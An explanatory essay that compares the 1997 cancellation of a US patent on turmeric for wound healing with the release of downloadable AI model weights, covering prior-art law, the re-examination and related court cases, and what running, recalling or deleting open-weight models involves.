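# Publication that cannot be undone: the turmeric patent and openly released AI model weights

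## What do prior art, model weights and the capability frontier mean?

In 1953 the *Journal of the Indian Medical Association* printed an article on the power of turmeric to heal wounds. The article later helped defeat a US patent on the same use, which two researchers in Mississippi had obtained in 1995. On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) released the weights of an AI model called Ergo. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with an internet connection and enough disk space can copy Ergo's. Some people worry, and others hope, that publications like these have effects their publishers cannot undo. Comparing the two cases requires some terms from patent law and AI.

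### Patents, claims and prior art

A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in one country for a limited term, now normally twenty years from the application. It does not give the holder permission to use the invention. Someone who patents a new wound dressing may still need a drug regulator's approval to sell it, and may still infringe someone else's older, broader patent.

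A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what others may not do without permission. MPR News' *Mpls law firm blocked turmeric patent, curried favor in India* (2007) was roughly right to describe the turmeric patent as granting exclusive rights to manufacture, distribute and sell turmeric to treat wounds, but the claims were more specific. The patent, Das and Cohly's *Use of turmeric in wound healing*, made six. Claim 1 covers a method of promoting healing by giving the patient "a wound-healing agent consisting of an effective amount of turmeric powder". The other five each add one condition to claim 1: the powder is given by mouth, on the skin or both ways, or the wound is surgical or an ulcer. An American clinic would therefore have needed permission to put turmeric powder on a surgical cut, but a grocer could go on selling turmeric for curry.

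Das and Cohly knew of a study of neem and turmeric used together to treat scabies in an Indian village, and they distinguished their own method because it used turmeric alone. The phrase "consisting of" makes that difference part of the claim, since in patent drafting it excludes further ingredients.

Patent law requires novelty because the public accepts a temporary restriction in exchange for the inventor's explanation of something new, which everyone may eventually use freely. If the public already had the invention, it would gain nothing, and people would need permission to do what they were already doing. By its own description, the turmeric patent came close to restricting something the public already had. Das and Cohly acknowledged that Indians had long used turmeric for sprains and inflammation and that any food store sold the powder, but wrote that they were "the first ones" to use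 it by itself on wounds. An old enough document describing that use could contradict them.

Prior art means such documents and, more generally, everything made public before a patent application's relevant date that an examiner or challenger can use against its claims. (The relevant date is, broadly, the date of the invention or of the filing, depending on the country and the period.) Prior art can defeat a claim by anticipation, where one earlier disclosure already contains every element of the claim, or by obviousness, where a skilled person would have reached the claim from what was already known. Down To Earth's *That's an old remedy* reported that India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body, raised both objections and pointed to the 1953 article. The US patent office ruled against the patent on 13 August 1997, according to Business Standard's *Us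 Revokes Haldi Patent*. The article was only part of the evidence, as CSIR had submitted 32 references, according to a letter in Down To Earth (1997).

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model works by arithmetic. Software turns text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and uses the result to predict which fragment of text is likely to come next. Training sets the weights, and for leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file, and anyone who gets a copy gets the model's ability to answer questions and write code without paying for the training.

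The size of the file depends on the number of weights (also called parameters) and how precisely the file stores each one. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, so Unsloth's guide to running the model, *Qwen3.8*, lists 56 gigabytes of memory for the uncompressed version. The largest downloadable model in the same family has 2.4 trillion parameters and takes up 4.9 terabytes. Engineers can shrink these files by storing each number less precisely, a technique called quantisation, usually with some loss of quality. At about four bits per number, the 27-billion-parameter model fits in 16 to 19 gigabytes, which a good gaming graphics card can hold. The 2.4-trillion-parameter model still needs 397 gigabytes at the strongest compression on offer.

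So a person needs suitable hardware as well as the file, and the hardware required varies widely. Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026) describes running the smaller model on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the French company Mistral put the model's weights online in October 2026 and that the compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre processors. Few people own four of these processors, but cloud companies rent them by the hour.

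*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework on the gap between a model being available and a given person being able to use it. Its worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, then among the best open-weight models. Running it at reduced precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Those prices are out of date, but the distinction still matters because a release reaches different people at different times, as hardware gets cheaper and compression improves.

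The third requirement is skill, which is the smallest of the three for anyone who only wants to run a model unmodified. Amazon's download page for Ergo includes the few lines of code needed to fetch the model and ask it a question. Changing a model's behaviour takes more knowledge but costs much less than training one from scratch.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Users reach a closed model only through servers that its developer or a partner controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a seven-step scale, from models that outsiders have no access to, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to releases that include the weights, training data and code without restrictions. "Open-weight" means less than "open source", whose standard definition requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's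 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included one. Licences also differ. Ergo comes with Amazon's own licence, while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has been online since June 2026 under the permissive MIT License (NVIDIA, *GLM-5.2*).

Whether a model can be recalled depends on who controls the machine it runs on. The operator of a closed model can watch for misuse, repair a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot make anyone adopt it. They also find that users can much more easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards, meaning the training or filters that should stop it from helping with harmful requests. Millward (2026) explained in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight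 AI Opportunity* that customers can either use Ergo through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, or download it and run it themselves. Amazon can switch off the model on Bedrock, but not the copies customers have downloaded.

### Three capability frontiers

The capability frontier is the most that AI models can do at a given date. People use the phrase with three meanings, which causes many disagreements about open weights.

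The capability frontier can mean the frontier of all models, including those that a developer keeps to itself. Bengio and colleagues give Google's Flamingo as their example of a model that outside users could not interact with at all. Outsiders can only estimate where this frontier lies, because they cannot test models they have no access to. The term can also mean the frontier of publicly available models, open or closed, which is what most published rankings measure. Finally, it can mean the open-weight frontier, which is the most that anyone can do with a model on hardware they control.

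Amazon's test results for Ergo show how far apart the best open-weight and closed models can be. On the company's own set of software engineering tasks, the best closed model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, completed 85.3% at the first attempt, while Ergo, the best open-weight model, completed 65.4%. The gap was far wider on a set of very long tasks, where Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 72.6% and Ergo 20.5%. But on DeepSWE, a public programming test, an open-weight model scored highest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 77.9%, compared with 75.2% for Fable 5.2.

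Amazon designed and ran the first two tests, so Ergo's lead over other open-weight models there deserves some caution. The gap between Ergo and the closed models is easier to believe, since Amazon had no reason to exaggerate it. The figures show that the distance between the open-weight and closed frontiers depends on the task, and a general index will hide some of that variation. Mozilla found that closed models held the top four places on one such index in September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four.

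Another measure of the distance is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo.

### Withdrawal and permanence

"Withdrawing" a model can mean no longer offering it, deleting copies of it, or making its capability unavailable. Each is a further degree of withdrawal and is harder to achieve than the one before.

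An offer ends if Amazon stops serving Ergo on Bedrock, or if Hugging Face, the site where most open-weight models are hosted, takes down Ergo's page. Bengio and colleagues judge that such removals put a significant barrier in front of casual malicious users, while a determined one can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

Deleting copies removes the file itself. A company whose closed model sits only on its own machines can do this in an afternoon. For GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 4 September 2026, it would take the cooperation of everyone who has the file. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* recorded 410,100 downloads within about a month of release. The number of holders must be smaller, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but nobody has a list of them. Erasing the originals would also leave modified versions in place. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*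 (2026), citing Hugging Face's autumn report, reported that developers had built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

Making the capability unavailable means that people can no longer do the same work with any model. If every copy of Ergo vanished, its users could still turn to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 58.6% on Amazon's software engineering tasks compared with Ergo's 65.4%, so they would lose rather little.

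A disclosure can be permanent because its legal effect lasts, because copies survive, or because people remember what they learned from it. The 1953 article is permanent in the legal sense. It counts against any later patent claim to the same use, even if no doctor ever reads it again. A challenger needs to produce and date only one copy.

Knowledge that people only remember can last just as long and have no legal effect. One man told MPR News that in India turmeric is the first thing people think of for a small cut, and Indians had known of this use for centuries before any medical journal printed it. *Judgement protects indigenous knowledge* explains that US law at the time recognised knowledge from abroad only if a patent or a publication had recorded it. CSIR therefore could not win by pointing to common practice, so it produced an ancient Sanskrit text alongside the 1953 paper.

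A model, by contrast, stays usable only while a copy of its weights survives, because no one can memorise several terabytes of numbers. If the last copy disappears, users lose the model until somebody pays to train another. But people who study a model remember what they learned after the file is gone. Bengio and colleagues warn, for instance, that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Deleting the open-weight model afterwards would not make the attackers forget those weaknesses.

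Are AI model weights that anyone can download as impossible to recall as a printed disclosure is in patent law? If no one can recover all the copies, is there another way to withdraw the dangerous capabilities that came with them?

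## How was the turmeric patent cancelled?

Suman Das and Hari Har Cohly, two researchers from India at the University of Mississippi Medical Center in Jackson, applied for their patent on 28 December 1993. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) granted it to the university on 28 March 1995, as number 5,401,504, and cancelled it three years later. Das said in an interview that he had wanted to test turmeric's traditional uses by biomedical standards, according to CASTAC's *Translating South Asian Classical Medicine for Global Markets*, a post on an anthropology blog. He thought the remedy "should be popularized", which in the United States meant developing it, and he saw no way to do that without a patent.

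Careful testing of an old remedy does not make it new, but Das had a point about incentives. A company that pays for clinical trials of a kitchen spice earns little from them if its competitors can sell the same powder.

### What the six claims covered

The patent's claims cover ways of treating a wound, not turmeric itself. Swaminomics' *The misreported Battle of Haldighati* pointed out that newspapers often missed this. Even *A Case Study of Turmeric and Neem Patent Revocation and Thereafter*, a thesis chapter with the most detailed account of the dispute, calls the patent a product patent.

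The claims also do not mention curcumin, the compound that Das and Cohly named as turmeric's active ingredient. They cover turmeric powder, so they probably would not have covered a doctor's use of purified curcumin to treat wounds. Das and Cohly recommended between 0.1 and 1 gram of powder a day for each square centimetre of wound. By mouth, they recommended at most 2.5 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight, which is less than a fifth of a gram for a 70-kilogram adult.

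The five narrower claims could survive even if claim 1 failed. An old document describing turmeric on wounds in general would defeat claim 1, but the university could still argue that nobody had described it on surgical wounds, the subject of claim 5. The patent's owners eventually tried a version of that argument.

### The evidence that turmeric worked

Das and Cohly anaesthetised 32 rats, cut a round wound 2.5 centimetres across in the back of each, and left the wounds open. They then randomly divided the rats into four groups. The control group received daily saline dressings. The second group had turmeric powder from an Illinois food company put directly on their wounds, about 2.5 grams per wound at the stated dose. The third group received both the powder on their wounds and turmeric in their drinking water. The fourth group received turmeric water and saline dressings.

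For the first ten days, the wounds were about the same size in all four groups. On days 17 and 25, they were significantly smaller in every group that received turmeric. By day 32, 38% of the controls had healed, compared with 75% of the rats that only drank turmeric and all of those with powder on their wounds. These percentages fit groups of eight, which would mean that three controls and six of the rats that only drank turmeric had healed. A difference of three animals is weak evidence that drinking turmeric helps. The evidence for putting the powder on wounds is stronger, but the controls got saline, so the experiment did not test whether turmeric works better than another dry powder.

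A pilot experiment on cells from human umbilical veins suggested how turmeric might work. Cells grown with a little turmeric took up roughly ten times as much of a radioactive marker of cell division as cells grown without it.

The patent also describes two patients with leg ulcers that had not healed with ordinary treatment. A 60-year-old construction worker had hit his shin on a cement mixer, and three months later the ulcer measured 3.4 by 1.7 centimetres and was still growing. His doctors dressed it with turmeric and had him keep the leg raised, and new skin had covered it by day 118. The other patient, aged 25, had an ulcer caused by poor circulation in a vein. Four skin grafts and a further operation to cover the ulcer had failed. It closed after 121 days of turmeric and was still closed at day 175. Two cases without controls are weak evidence, particularly as the construction worker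 also wore a supportive bandage.

The quality of this evidence did not affect the outcome. CSIR, the Indian research council that challenged the patent, had no reason to dispute the results, because it argued that Indians had known for centuries that turmeric heals wounds. The patent's only evidence that the use was new was Das and Cohly's own word.

The examiner who granted the patent had cited three earlier US patents and seven other documents. These included a 1993 article from an Indian veterinary journal, two Japanese filings on ulcers, and the scabies study that Das and Cohly had discussed. The list did not include the 1953 article from the *Journal of the Indian Medical Association*, although Das and Cohly had given the examiner a strong hint about where to look by citing an Indian medical journal for turmeric's traditional uses. *Curcuma Longa*, a Business Standard editorial on the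 case, said the office had no reason to grant the patent.

### CSIR's request

CSIR had decided to act by the summer of 1996. In Outlook India's *Turmeric Biopiracy*, N.R. Subbaram, the head of its intellectual property division, promised an immediate challenge. On 30 July, Down To Earth reported the council's objection, which already relied on the 1953 article. *Turmeric Biopiracy* also reported that the Central Drug Research Institute in Lucknow, one of CSIR's own laboratories, had responded to the American patent by applying for a patent on turmeric's wound-healing property. If that application covered only putting turmeric on wounds, the same earlier publications would have counted against it.

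The formal request followed on 28 October 1996. The USPTO's official notice, *Requests for Reexaminations Filed*, lists it under control number 90/004,433. The office recorded the requester as Merchant, Gould, Smith, Edell, Welter & Schmidt, the Minneapolis law firm that CSIR had hired, and the notice does not name CSIR. A Washington firm, Wenderoth, Lind & Ponack, represented the university.

Some reports date the challenge differently. Iype's *The battle of haldi is over; the war lies ahead* dates CSIR's petition to June 1996, possibly because he had the earlier objection in mind. Rediff's *Turmeric an Indian discovery, says US patent office* dates the challenge to March 1995, when the office granted the patent. Its headline is also wrong, because the office did not rule on who discovered turmeric. The official notice should settle the date, and Rediff's *Why CSIR won the battle of Haldi*,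 which reprints CSIR's own statement, gives the same date.

CSIR used a procedure called ex parte re-examination, which anyone may request at any time. The request must rest on earlier patents or printed publications and raise what USPTO's *Citation of Prior Art and Ex Parte Reexamination of Patents* calls a "substantial new question of patentability". Testimony about household use does not count, even if the use was in the United States.

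"Ex parte" means only one side takes part. Once the office accepts a request, the examiner and the patent's owner argue the case, and CASTAC describes India's lawyers as spectators from then on. In a decision on a different patent, the head of the USPTO noted that the examiner "did not, and could not" have the requester's views on the owner's arguments. CSIR therefore had to put its whole case into the opening papers, including answers to any defence it could foresee. This may be one reason it sent so many documents when a single good one would have been enough.

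### The thirty-two references

*A Case Study of Turmeric and Neem Patent Revocation and Thereafter* reproduces the list, which opens with the 1953 article, a four-page paper that Down To Earth's *Knowledge without power* (1997) attributes to M.L. Gujral, N.K. Chowdhury and P.N. Saxena. The other 31 items include reference works on Indian medicinal plants, a 1958 home-remedies book, a popular science article called "Haldi Can Heal", and several laboratory papers on the chemistry of curcumin. About ten have Sanskrit, Hindi or Urdu titles.

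The thesis's copy of the list contains errors. Two entries by different authors have the same title, year and page number, and another gives a publisher's name in place of a title. The copy shows what kind of evidence CSIR relied on, but it is not accurate enough to track down every page.

The 32 references listed in the thesis date from 1920, for a volume of the *Khazanatul Adviya*, to 1993, and twenty are from 1980 or after. According to the thesis, some of the references were more than a hundred years old. None of the listed dates is that early, but some of the listed works are modern printings of much older texts. They include a 1980 edition of the *Sushruta Samhita*, an ancient Sanskrit treatise best known for its coverage of surgery, and a 1969 edition of the *Bhavaprakasha*, a sixteenth-century medical compendium.

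The age of the edition matters because the law required a printed publication from before a certain date. A book printed in 1980 meets that requirement better than a manuscript copied a thousand years earlier. For the novelty ground on which the patent office relied, the date was 28 December 1992, one year before the application. The two references from 1993 were therefore too late for that ground, and the other items needed only to have been in print before that date and to describe the same treatment.

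CSIR and Down To Earth later disagreed about which references had won the case. Down To Earth reported that CSIR had relied on the 1953 paper because ancient Ayurvedic scriptures could not pass the American test. CSIR objected in a letter, printed in Down To Earth's *CSIR speaks* (1997), that Ayurvedic works were among its references. The reporter, Sumita Dasgupta, replied by asking whether India would have won with the scriptures alone. She added that the 1953 paper was the first evidence CSIR had cited and that the scriptures had only supported it.

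Both sides overstated their case. The magazine was wrong that scriptures could not count, because a printed edition of an old text is still a printed publication. But Dasgupta was right that a modern medical paper made the challenge much safer, because an examiner could read it in English, its date was beyond doubt, and it was about healing wounds.

CSIR got the patent cancelled by sending Washington books that mentioned the remedy. Many retellings instead credit the collective memory of Indian households, which is the reason so many books mentioned it.

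### Powder and paste

In March 1997, five months after the request, the examiner rejected all six claims. Raghunath Mashelkar, who ran CSIR at the time, quotes the office in *Keeping traditional knowledge free* as finding the method "anticipated by the submitted references". He was not neutral, but the thesis has the same words. This first rejection probably explains why John Gould, a partner in CSIR's law firm, remembered the good news arriving in the spring of 1997. Gould told MPR News that people kept asking him about the case when he lectured in India while it was open.

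The owners could still respond. Almost the only source for what they said is the thesis, which is second-hand and sometimes imprecise about the law. The correspondence should be in the patent office's file, which was open to the public, with copies available for a fee, according to the October 1996 notice.

According to the thesis, the owners argued that turmeric powder and paste have different physical properties and that the body absorbs them differently. A skilled person who knew that a paste helped wounds, they said, could not have expected with reasonable certainty that a powder would help too. Presumably some of CSIR's references described pastes. The argument makes legal sense because claim 1 specified powder. If the old books described only pastes, the examiner would have needed a further reason to treat the powder as old or obvious.

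The patent office may have suggested the distinction. Before CSIR filed its request, Outlook India reported that the office defended the patent by saying that the public already used turmeric ointment on wounds but that its use as a powder was unknown. The magazine called this false, "as many grandmas would vouch".

The examiner answered that, in view of the earlier documents, paste and powder were "equivalent" for healing wounds, and rejected the claims again. This seems right, since powder sprinkled on an open wound soon gets wet, and the patent itself supports it. Das and Cohly had given some rats the powder stirred into water and reported that this worked as well, though less reliably. They had also mentioned a turmeric paste for scabies as background to their invention, and did not suggest that a paste and a powder would act differently.

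### The retreat to surgical wounds

According to the thesis, after this second rejection the owners gave up the original claims and asked for a much narrower one, covering the use of turmeric on a surgical wound that will not heal. They said that none of the references disclosed or suggested this use, and cited the two patients as support.

Narrowing a claim is a standard response to prior art and often works, but this patent contained limited evidence for the narrower claim. The construction worker's ulcer began with a blow from a cement mixer, so it was not a surgical wound in the ordinary sense. The rats did have surgical wounds, but these were wounds that could heal, and even some of those in the control group had closed by the end. The new claim therefore rested mainly on the younger man, whose grafts and a later operation had broken down into an ulcer.

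The examiner also rejected this claim. The thesis says the claim was anticipated because it was obvious, which confuses two separate objections. Obviousness is the easier one to understand, since a surgeon who had read that turmeric heals wounds and ulcers would readily think to try it on an incision that had become an ulcer.

The timing of this exchange is less clear. According to CSIR's statement, as printed by Rediff, the office rejected all six original claims on 13 August 1997 for lack of novelty, under section 102(b) of the patent statute, and for obviousness, under section 103(a). The office could not have rejected those claims if the owners had already dropped them. In *Judgement protects indigenous knowledge*, written after the August decision, Payal Sampat reported that Cohly said he and Das might limit their claim to surgical wounds. So the owners probably narrowed their claims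 after 13 August, and the final rejection probably came later in 1997. Sampat understood Cohly to be planning a second patent, but Cohly may have meant the amendment to the first.

### From rejection to certificate

The patent office published the certificate cancelling the turmeric patent's claims on 21 April 1998, almost eighteen months after CSIR's request and eight months after the Indian press had celebrated. Most accounts date the patent's end to 13 August 1997, but that was when the office issued a rejection, which the owners could still contest. The patent formally remained in force because the office publishes such a certificate only when the time for appeal has run out. Iype wrote in August 1997 that the battle had gone on for nearly two years, but it had then lasted less than ten months.

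The Google Patents page for Das and Cohly's patent could easily mislead readers. It labels the patent "Expired - Fee Related", which suggests that the owners stopped paying to keep it, and still prints all six claims. Google warns that the label is an assumption and not a legal conclusion. The certificate appears further down the page, as a second publication with the suffix B1.

The same page records that the university transferred the patent to Das and Cohly personally, but gives no date. The notice of October 1996 still lists the university as the owner, so the transfer was presumably recorded later, perhaps during the re-examination. The thesis attributes the arguments throughout to "the inventors". The university may have lost interest and left the two researchers to defend the patent on their own.

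### What it cost, and how hard it was

CSIR spent 500,000 rupees on the challenge, or roughly $14,000 at the time, according to Down To Earth. CASTAC reports that most of the money went on certified translations. It also says the lawyers translated all 32 references, which cannot be right, since about two thirds of them have English titles. If most of the money did go on translating the other third, CSIR spent it on the evidence it may have needed least, since those translations were insurance in case the 1953 paper was not enough.

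Usha Menon, a researcher at an Indian government institute, told Down To Earth that contesting every such patent worldwide would be expensive, and suggested that India fund research with commercial aims instead. India later took a third course and built a searchable library of its published remedies. V.P. Sharma, the director of the Malaria Research Centre in New Delhi, questioned the excitement, since Indians were not strong competitors in selling products made from these plants.

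The patent was also unusually easy to attack. Down To Earth counted twelve turmeric patents in the US database and judged this one the simplest and most rudimentary. The patent office had already granted the other eleven, although India Environment Portal's *Unfounded euphoria* describes them as pending. Das and Cohly had claimed one familiar ingredient, in the form sold in shops, for a purpose many Indians would have recognised at once. Almost any book that described putting turmeric powder on a wound would have been enough evidence against it. Another of the patents, owned by General Foods, covers food colourings made by reacting turmeric's curcumin with metal ions. Indians had long coloured food with turmeric, but a challenger to that patent would have needed a document describing the reaction, or something close enough to make it obvious.

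Some people doubted that the case was worth bringing. S. Majumdar, an Indian patent attorney who often works with CSIR's American lawyers, told MPR News that it was "absolutely a political action" with no business reason behind it. An American patent could not stop anyone in India from using turmeric, and he did not think the patent would have had much effect on the country's turmeric industry. CSIR was more interested in the precedent. It believed this was the first successful challenge to a US patent based on the traditional knowledge of a developing country, and said that the patent office had not even agreed to consider earlier complaints about neem.

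CASTAC goes further and credits the political pressure with the result. It says the outcry in India made the patent office take the re-examination seriously, and that the office assigned a new examiner of South Asian descent to show sensitivity to the issue. Publicity may well have affected who handled the file and how carefully, but it probably did not decide the outcome, because the claims were broad and the documents against them were good. The failure over neem does not show that pressure was needed either. Business Standard pointed out that the neem patent was for a new process of preserving a substance from the seeds, and a book recording that Indians had always used neem would not have described that process.

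## Why does a publication count against later patents for good?

The turmeric claims failed the novelty and obviousness tests in sections 102 and 103 of the US patent statute (title 35 of the United States Code). Both sections compare a claim with what was public before a fixed date, and nothing that happens later can change what was public before that date.

### The statute in 1997 and since 2013

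The United States Code's *Conditions for patentability; novelty and loss of right to patent* (2010) contains the wording that applied to Das and Cohly, because Congress had not changed the two relevant paragraphs in the meantime. Paragraph (a) denied a patent if, before the applicant made the invention, others in the United States knew of it or used it, or a patent or printed publication in any country described it. Paragraph (b) denied a patent if, more than a year before the application, a patent or printed publication in any country described the invention, or it was in public use or on sale in the United States.

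Use abroad did not count against a US patent, so CSIR could not rely on common practice in India. But if a family in Mississippi had openly treated cuts with turmeric powder in 1990, a court might have held that against the patent. The usual defence of this rule was that American courts could check a printed page more easily than testimony about habits abroad, but the rule disadvantaged people whose knowledge was mostly unwritten.

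The year in paragraph (b) is called the grace period. An inventor could describe an invention at a conference, see whether anyone was interested, and still apply within twelve months. Under paragraph (a), an applicant could also overcome someone else's recent publication by proving that they had made the invention first. Neither option helped against a document published more than a year before the application, so Das and Cohly could not have overcome the 1953 article even with laboratory notebooks showing that they had made the invention in 1950.

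Congress has since replaced this text, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *U.S. Code, Title 35* dates the change to 16 March 2013. Examiners now go by the application's effective filing date, which is the date of the application itself or of an earlier one it builds on, rather than by who invented first. *Prior Art Under Post-AIA 35 U.S.C. §102(a)*, a chapter of a legal treatise, lists what counts as prior art under the new text, including patents, printed publications, public use, sales and anything else available to the public. Use and sales abroad now count too, so an unrecorded Indian remedy can defeat an American application if someone can prove that people used it. A challenger with only testimony still cannot use re-examination and must choose another procedure or go to court.

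The new grace period is narrower in one respect. It protects inventors for a year against their own disclosures, but it protects them against other people's disclosures only if those came from the inventor or followed the inventor's own publication. Europe is stricter, and an inventor who publishes on Monday and files a European application on Tuesday usually cannot get the patent.

### What makes a document public

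The statute does not define "printed publication". The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, looks at whether people interested in the subject could have found the document with reasonable effort.

A single catalogued thesis in one library can be enough to defeat a later patent claim, as the Federal Circuit held in *In re Hall* (1986). Leo Hall, who wanted an American patent, conceded that Peter Foldi's doctoral thesis on a starch-splitting enzyme would defeat his claims if the public had access to it before 27 February 1978. Foldi had submitted the thesis at Freiburg University in West Germany. The university library received its copies on 4 November 1977, and the head of its loan department estimated that readers could use them from about the start of December. Hall objected that nobody could give the exact day of cataloguing, and that one thesis in one library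 was not really accessible. The court rejected both arguments, accepting the library's normal practice as evidence of the date.

An examiner also does not have to show that anyone read the document, according to the USPTO's manual, *"Printed Publications" as Prior Art* (2024). The number of copies matters less than who may see them. In one case the manual describes, reports on a military computer system had gone to about fifty organisations, but the court did not treat them as published because the library that held them admitted only people working on the project.

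A document can also be open to everyone but too hard to find to count as a publication. In the Federal Circuit's *In Re Marshall W. Cronyn* (1989), some student theses were indexed only on cards in a shoebox, filed by the students' names. The court held that this did not make the theses accessible to people interested in chemistry. The manual gives a similar example of a technical report that was online but did not count, because the website listed reports only by author or year and its keyword search was unreliable.

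### Why taking a document down does not help

In October 1998 Carol Klopfenstein, John Brent and a colleague showed a poster at a meeting of cereal chemists. They had found that soy fibre lowers cholesterol more after two passes through an extruder. The poster's fourteen printed slides stayed up for two and a half days, and went up again for less than a day at Kansas State University in November. The three handed out no copies, and no library catalogued the slides. When Klopfenstein and Brent applied for a patent on 30 October 2000, the examiner rejected it because of their own poster.

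The Federal Circuit upheld the rejection in *In Re Carol F. Klopfenstein and John L. Brent, Jr* (2004). The court considered how long the display had lasted, how expert the viewers were, whether the presenters could reasonably expect nobody to copy it, and how easy copying would have been. It found that about three days of display was long enough. Many of the viewers were cereal chemists, no notice forbade notes or photographs, and the new information fit on a few slides of short bullet points.

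The posters had been down for almost three years when the examiner rejected the application. That made no difference, because taking them down in November could not change what chemists had been able to read in October. The rule is meant to stop inventors from using a patent to take back what was "already in the possession of the public", as the Federal Circuit explained in *Cronyn*, quoting an older decision. A chemist who had copied the slides still had the method after the posters came down, and a patent would have stopped her from using it.

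Web pages raise the same issue more often, since their owners can delete them at any time. Under the office's manual, examiners can rely on the Wayback Machine, an archive that keeps dated copies of web pages, including pages that have since disappeared. An applicant who disputes the date on a copy has to produce evidence. Examiners are also instructed to save a copy of any online document that may not be available later.

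Quick removal can still matter, because a post that disappears within minutes may never have been accessible enough to count. The manual lists how long a post was up as one of the factors for social media. A challenger also has to prove what the document contained and when the public could see it. In a case about an archery sight, a magazine advertisement failed as prior art because the magazine went out ten days after the patent application, and a separate mailing failed because nobody could show when it had arrived. If every copy of a document is lost and no witness can reconstruct it, it is still prior art in principle, but nobody can use it.

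### Workable instructions, but no proof that they work

A document anticipates a patent claim only if a skilled reader could carry out the invention from it without undue experimentation. Lawyers call this an enabling disclosure. In *Elan Pharmaceuticals Inc v. Mayo Foundation for Medical Education and Research*, a lower court had found that an earlier patent anticipated two patents on animals carrying a mutation linked to Alzheimer's disease. In 2003, the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the lower court first had to decide whether the earlier patent gave workable instructions.

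An earlier document can fail this test by covering too much. Mondaq's *Anticipatory prior art reference must enable invention without undue experimentation* describes a dispute over riluzole, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. An older patent disclosed a formula covering hundreds or thousands of compounds, for use against several diseases. The trial court found that using riluzole for ALS on the basis of that patent would have taken excessive experimentation, so the older patent did not anticipate the newer one. A home remedy passes the test much more easily, because someone who reads that sprinkling turmeric powder on a cut helps it can do so without experimenting.

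A publication can count against a later patent without proving that the treatment works. The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Gary H. Rasmusson and Glenn F. Reynolds, Appellants, v. Smithkline Beecham Corporation* (2005), on treating prostate cancer with the drug finasteride. Rasmusson had filed the first of nine applications in 1987. SmithKline had a filing date of June 1990 for a similar treatment, so Rasmusson needed the date of one of his first three applications. The court refused him that date because those applications contained no data showing that finasteride treated the cancer, and a specialist at the time would not have believed that it did. The court reasoned that if plausibility were enough, people could patent "respectable guesses" and collect the reward when somebody else proved one right.

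But Rasmusson had also applied for a European patent, and that application became public in October 1988. The court held that it could count against SmithKline's claims without any proof that finasteride worked. It told the patent office's appeal board to decide whether the European application anticipated those claims, and whether it also defeated Rasmusson's own American application, which now had a date of June 1995. A text that was too weak to earn him a patent might therefore stop both sides from getting one. The court relied on an earlier dispute over a cancer drug, in which a scientific article anticipated a later patent on the same treatment even though the article reported that the treatment had failed.

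A patent would stop readers of an old book from following its advice. That would be just as unfair to them if new evidence showed the book was right, although refusing the patent seems hard on whoever did the testing.

Das's point about incentives is the main objection to this rule. Haesler (2022), in *WHAM evidence summary*, was still asking what the best evidence was for using turmeric on wounds, 25 years after the patent office ruled. *Turmeric Polymer Fiber Mats (T-PFMs)*, a March 2026 paper on a new kind of dressing, reports that no wound product with turmeric powder as its main active ingredient is on sale. That fits Das's argument, although the reason may be that doctors have better dressings.

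### Claim 1, element by element

Claim 1 of the turmeric patent has four elements. The treatment must promote the healing of a wound, the agent must consist of turmeric alone, the turmeric must be in powder form, and there must be enough of it to work. Das and Cohly defined wounds broadly, to include any injury that breaks, cuts, pierces or tears the skin or other tissue. This definition made the claim cover more treatments, but it also meant that more old texts could count against it.

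The table compares the first three elements with different kinds of earlier disclosure. The scabies study and the household practice are real, while the three books are hypothetical examples.

| Earlier disclosure | For a wound? | Turmeric alone? | Powder? | Effect on claim 1 in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 scabies study | Doubtful | No, with neem | No, a paste | No anticipation |
| Book: sprinkle turmeric powder on a cut | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anticipation |
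| Book: mix turmeric with water and spread it on a cut | Yes | Yes, apart from the water | Disputed | Obviousness, perhaps anticipation |
| Book: mix turmeric with oil and spread it on a cut | Yes | No | Disputed | Obviousness at most |
| Unrecorded household use in India | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The fourth element adds little, because claim 1 gives no figure for the amount, and an instruction to cover a cut with turmeric already implies using enough to help.

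The water paste is the hardest case. Anticipation requires the same thing, not something nearly the same, so the examiner's statement that paste and powder were "equivalent" was a reason to find the claim obvious rather than anticipated. But a water paste arguably anticipated it too. Claim 2 is a narrower version of claim 1 and covers turmeric taken by mouth, so claim 1 must cover that too. Das and Cohly explained that a patient could take the powder in drinking water. If the claim covers turmeric powder stirred into a glass of water, it is hard to see why it would not cover the same powder mixed with less water and spread on a cut.

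Claim 1 allows no active ingredient besides turmeric, but an old recipe might also have relied on oil. An examiner would then have to use section 103 and explain why a skilled person would have expected turmeric to work without the oil.

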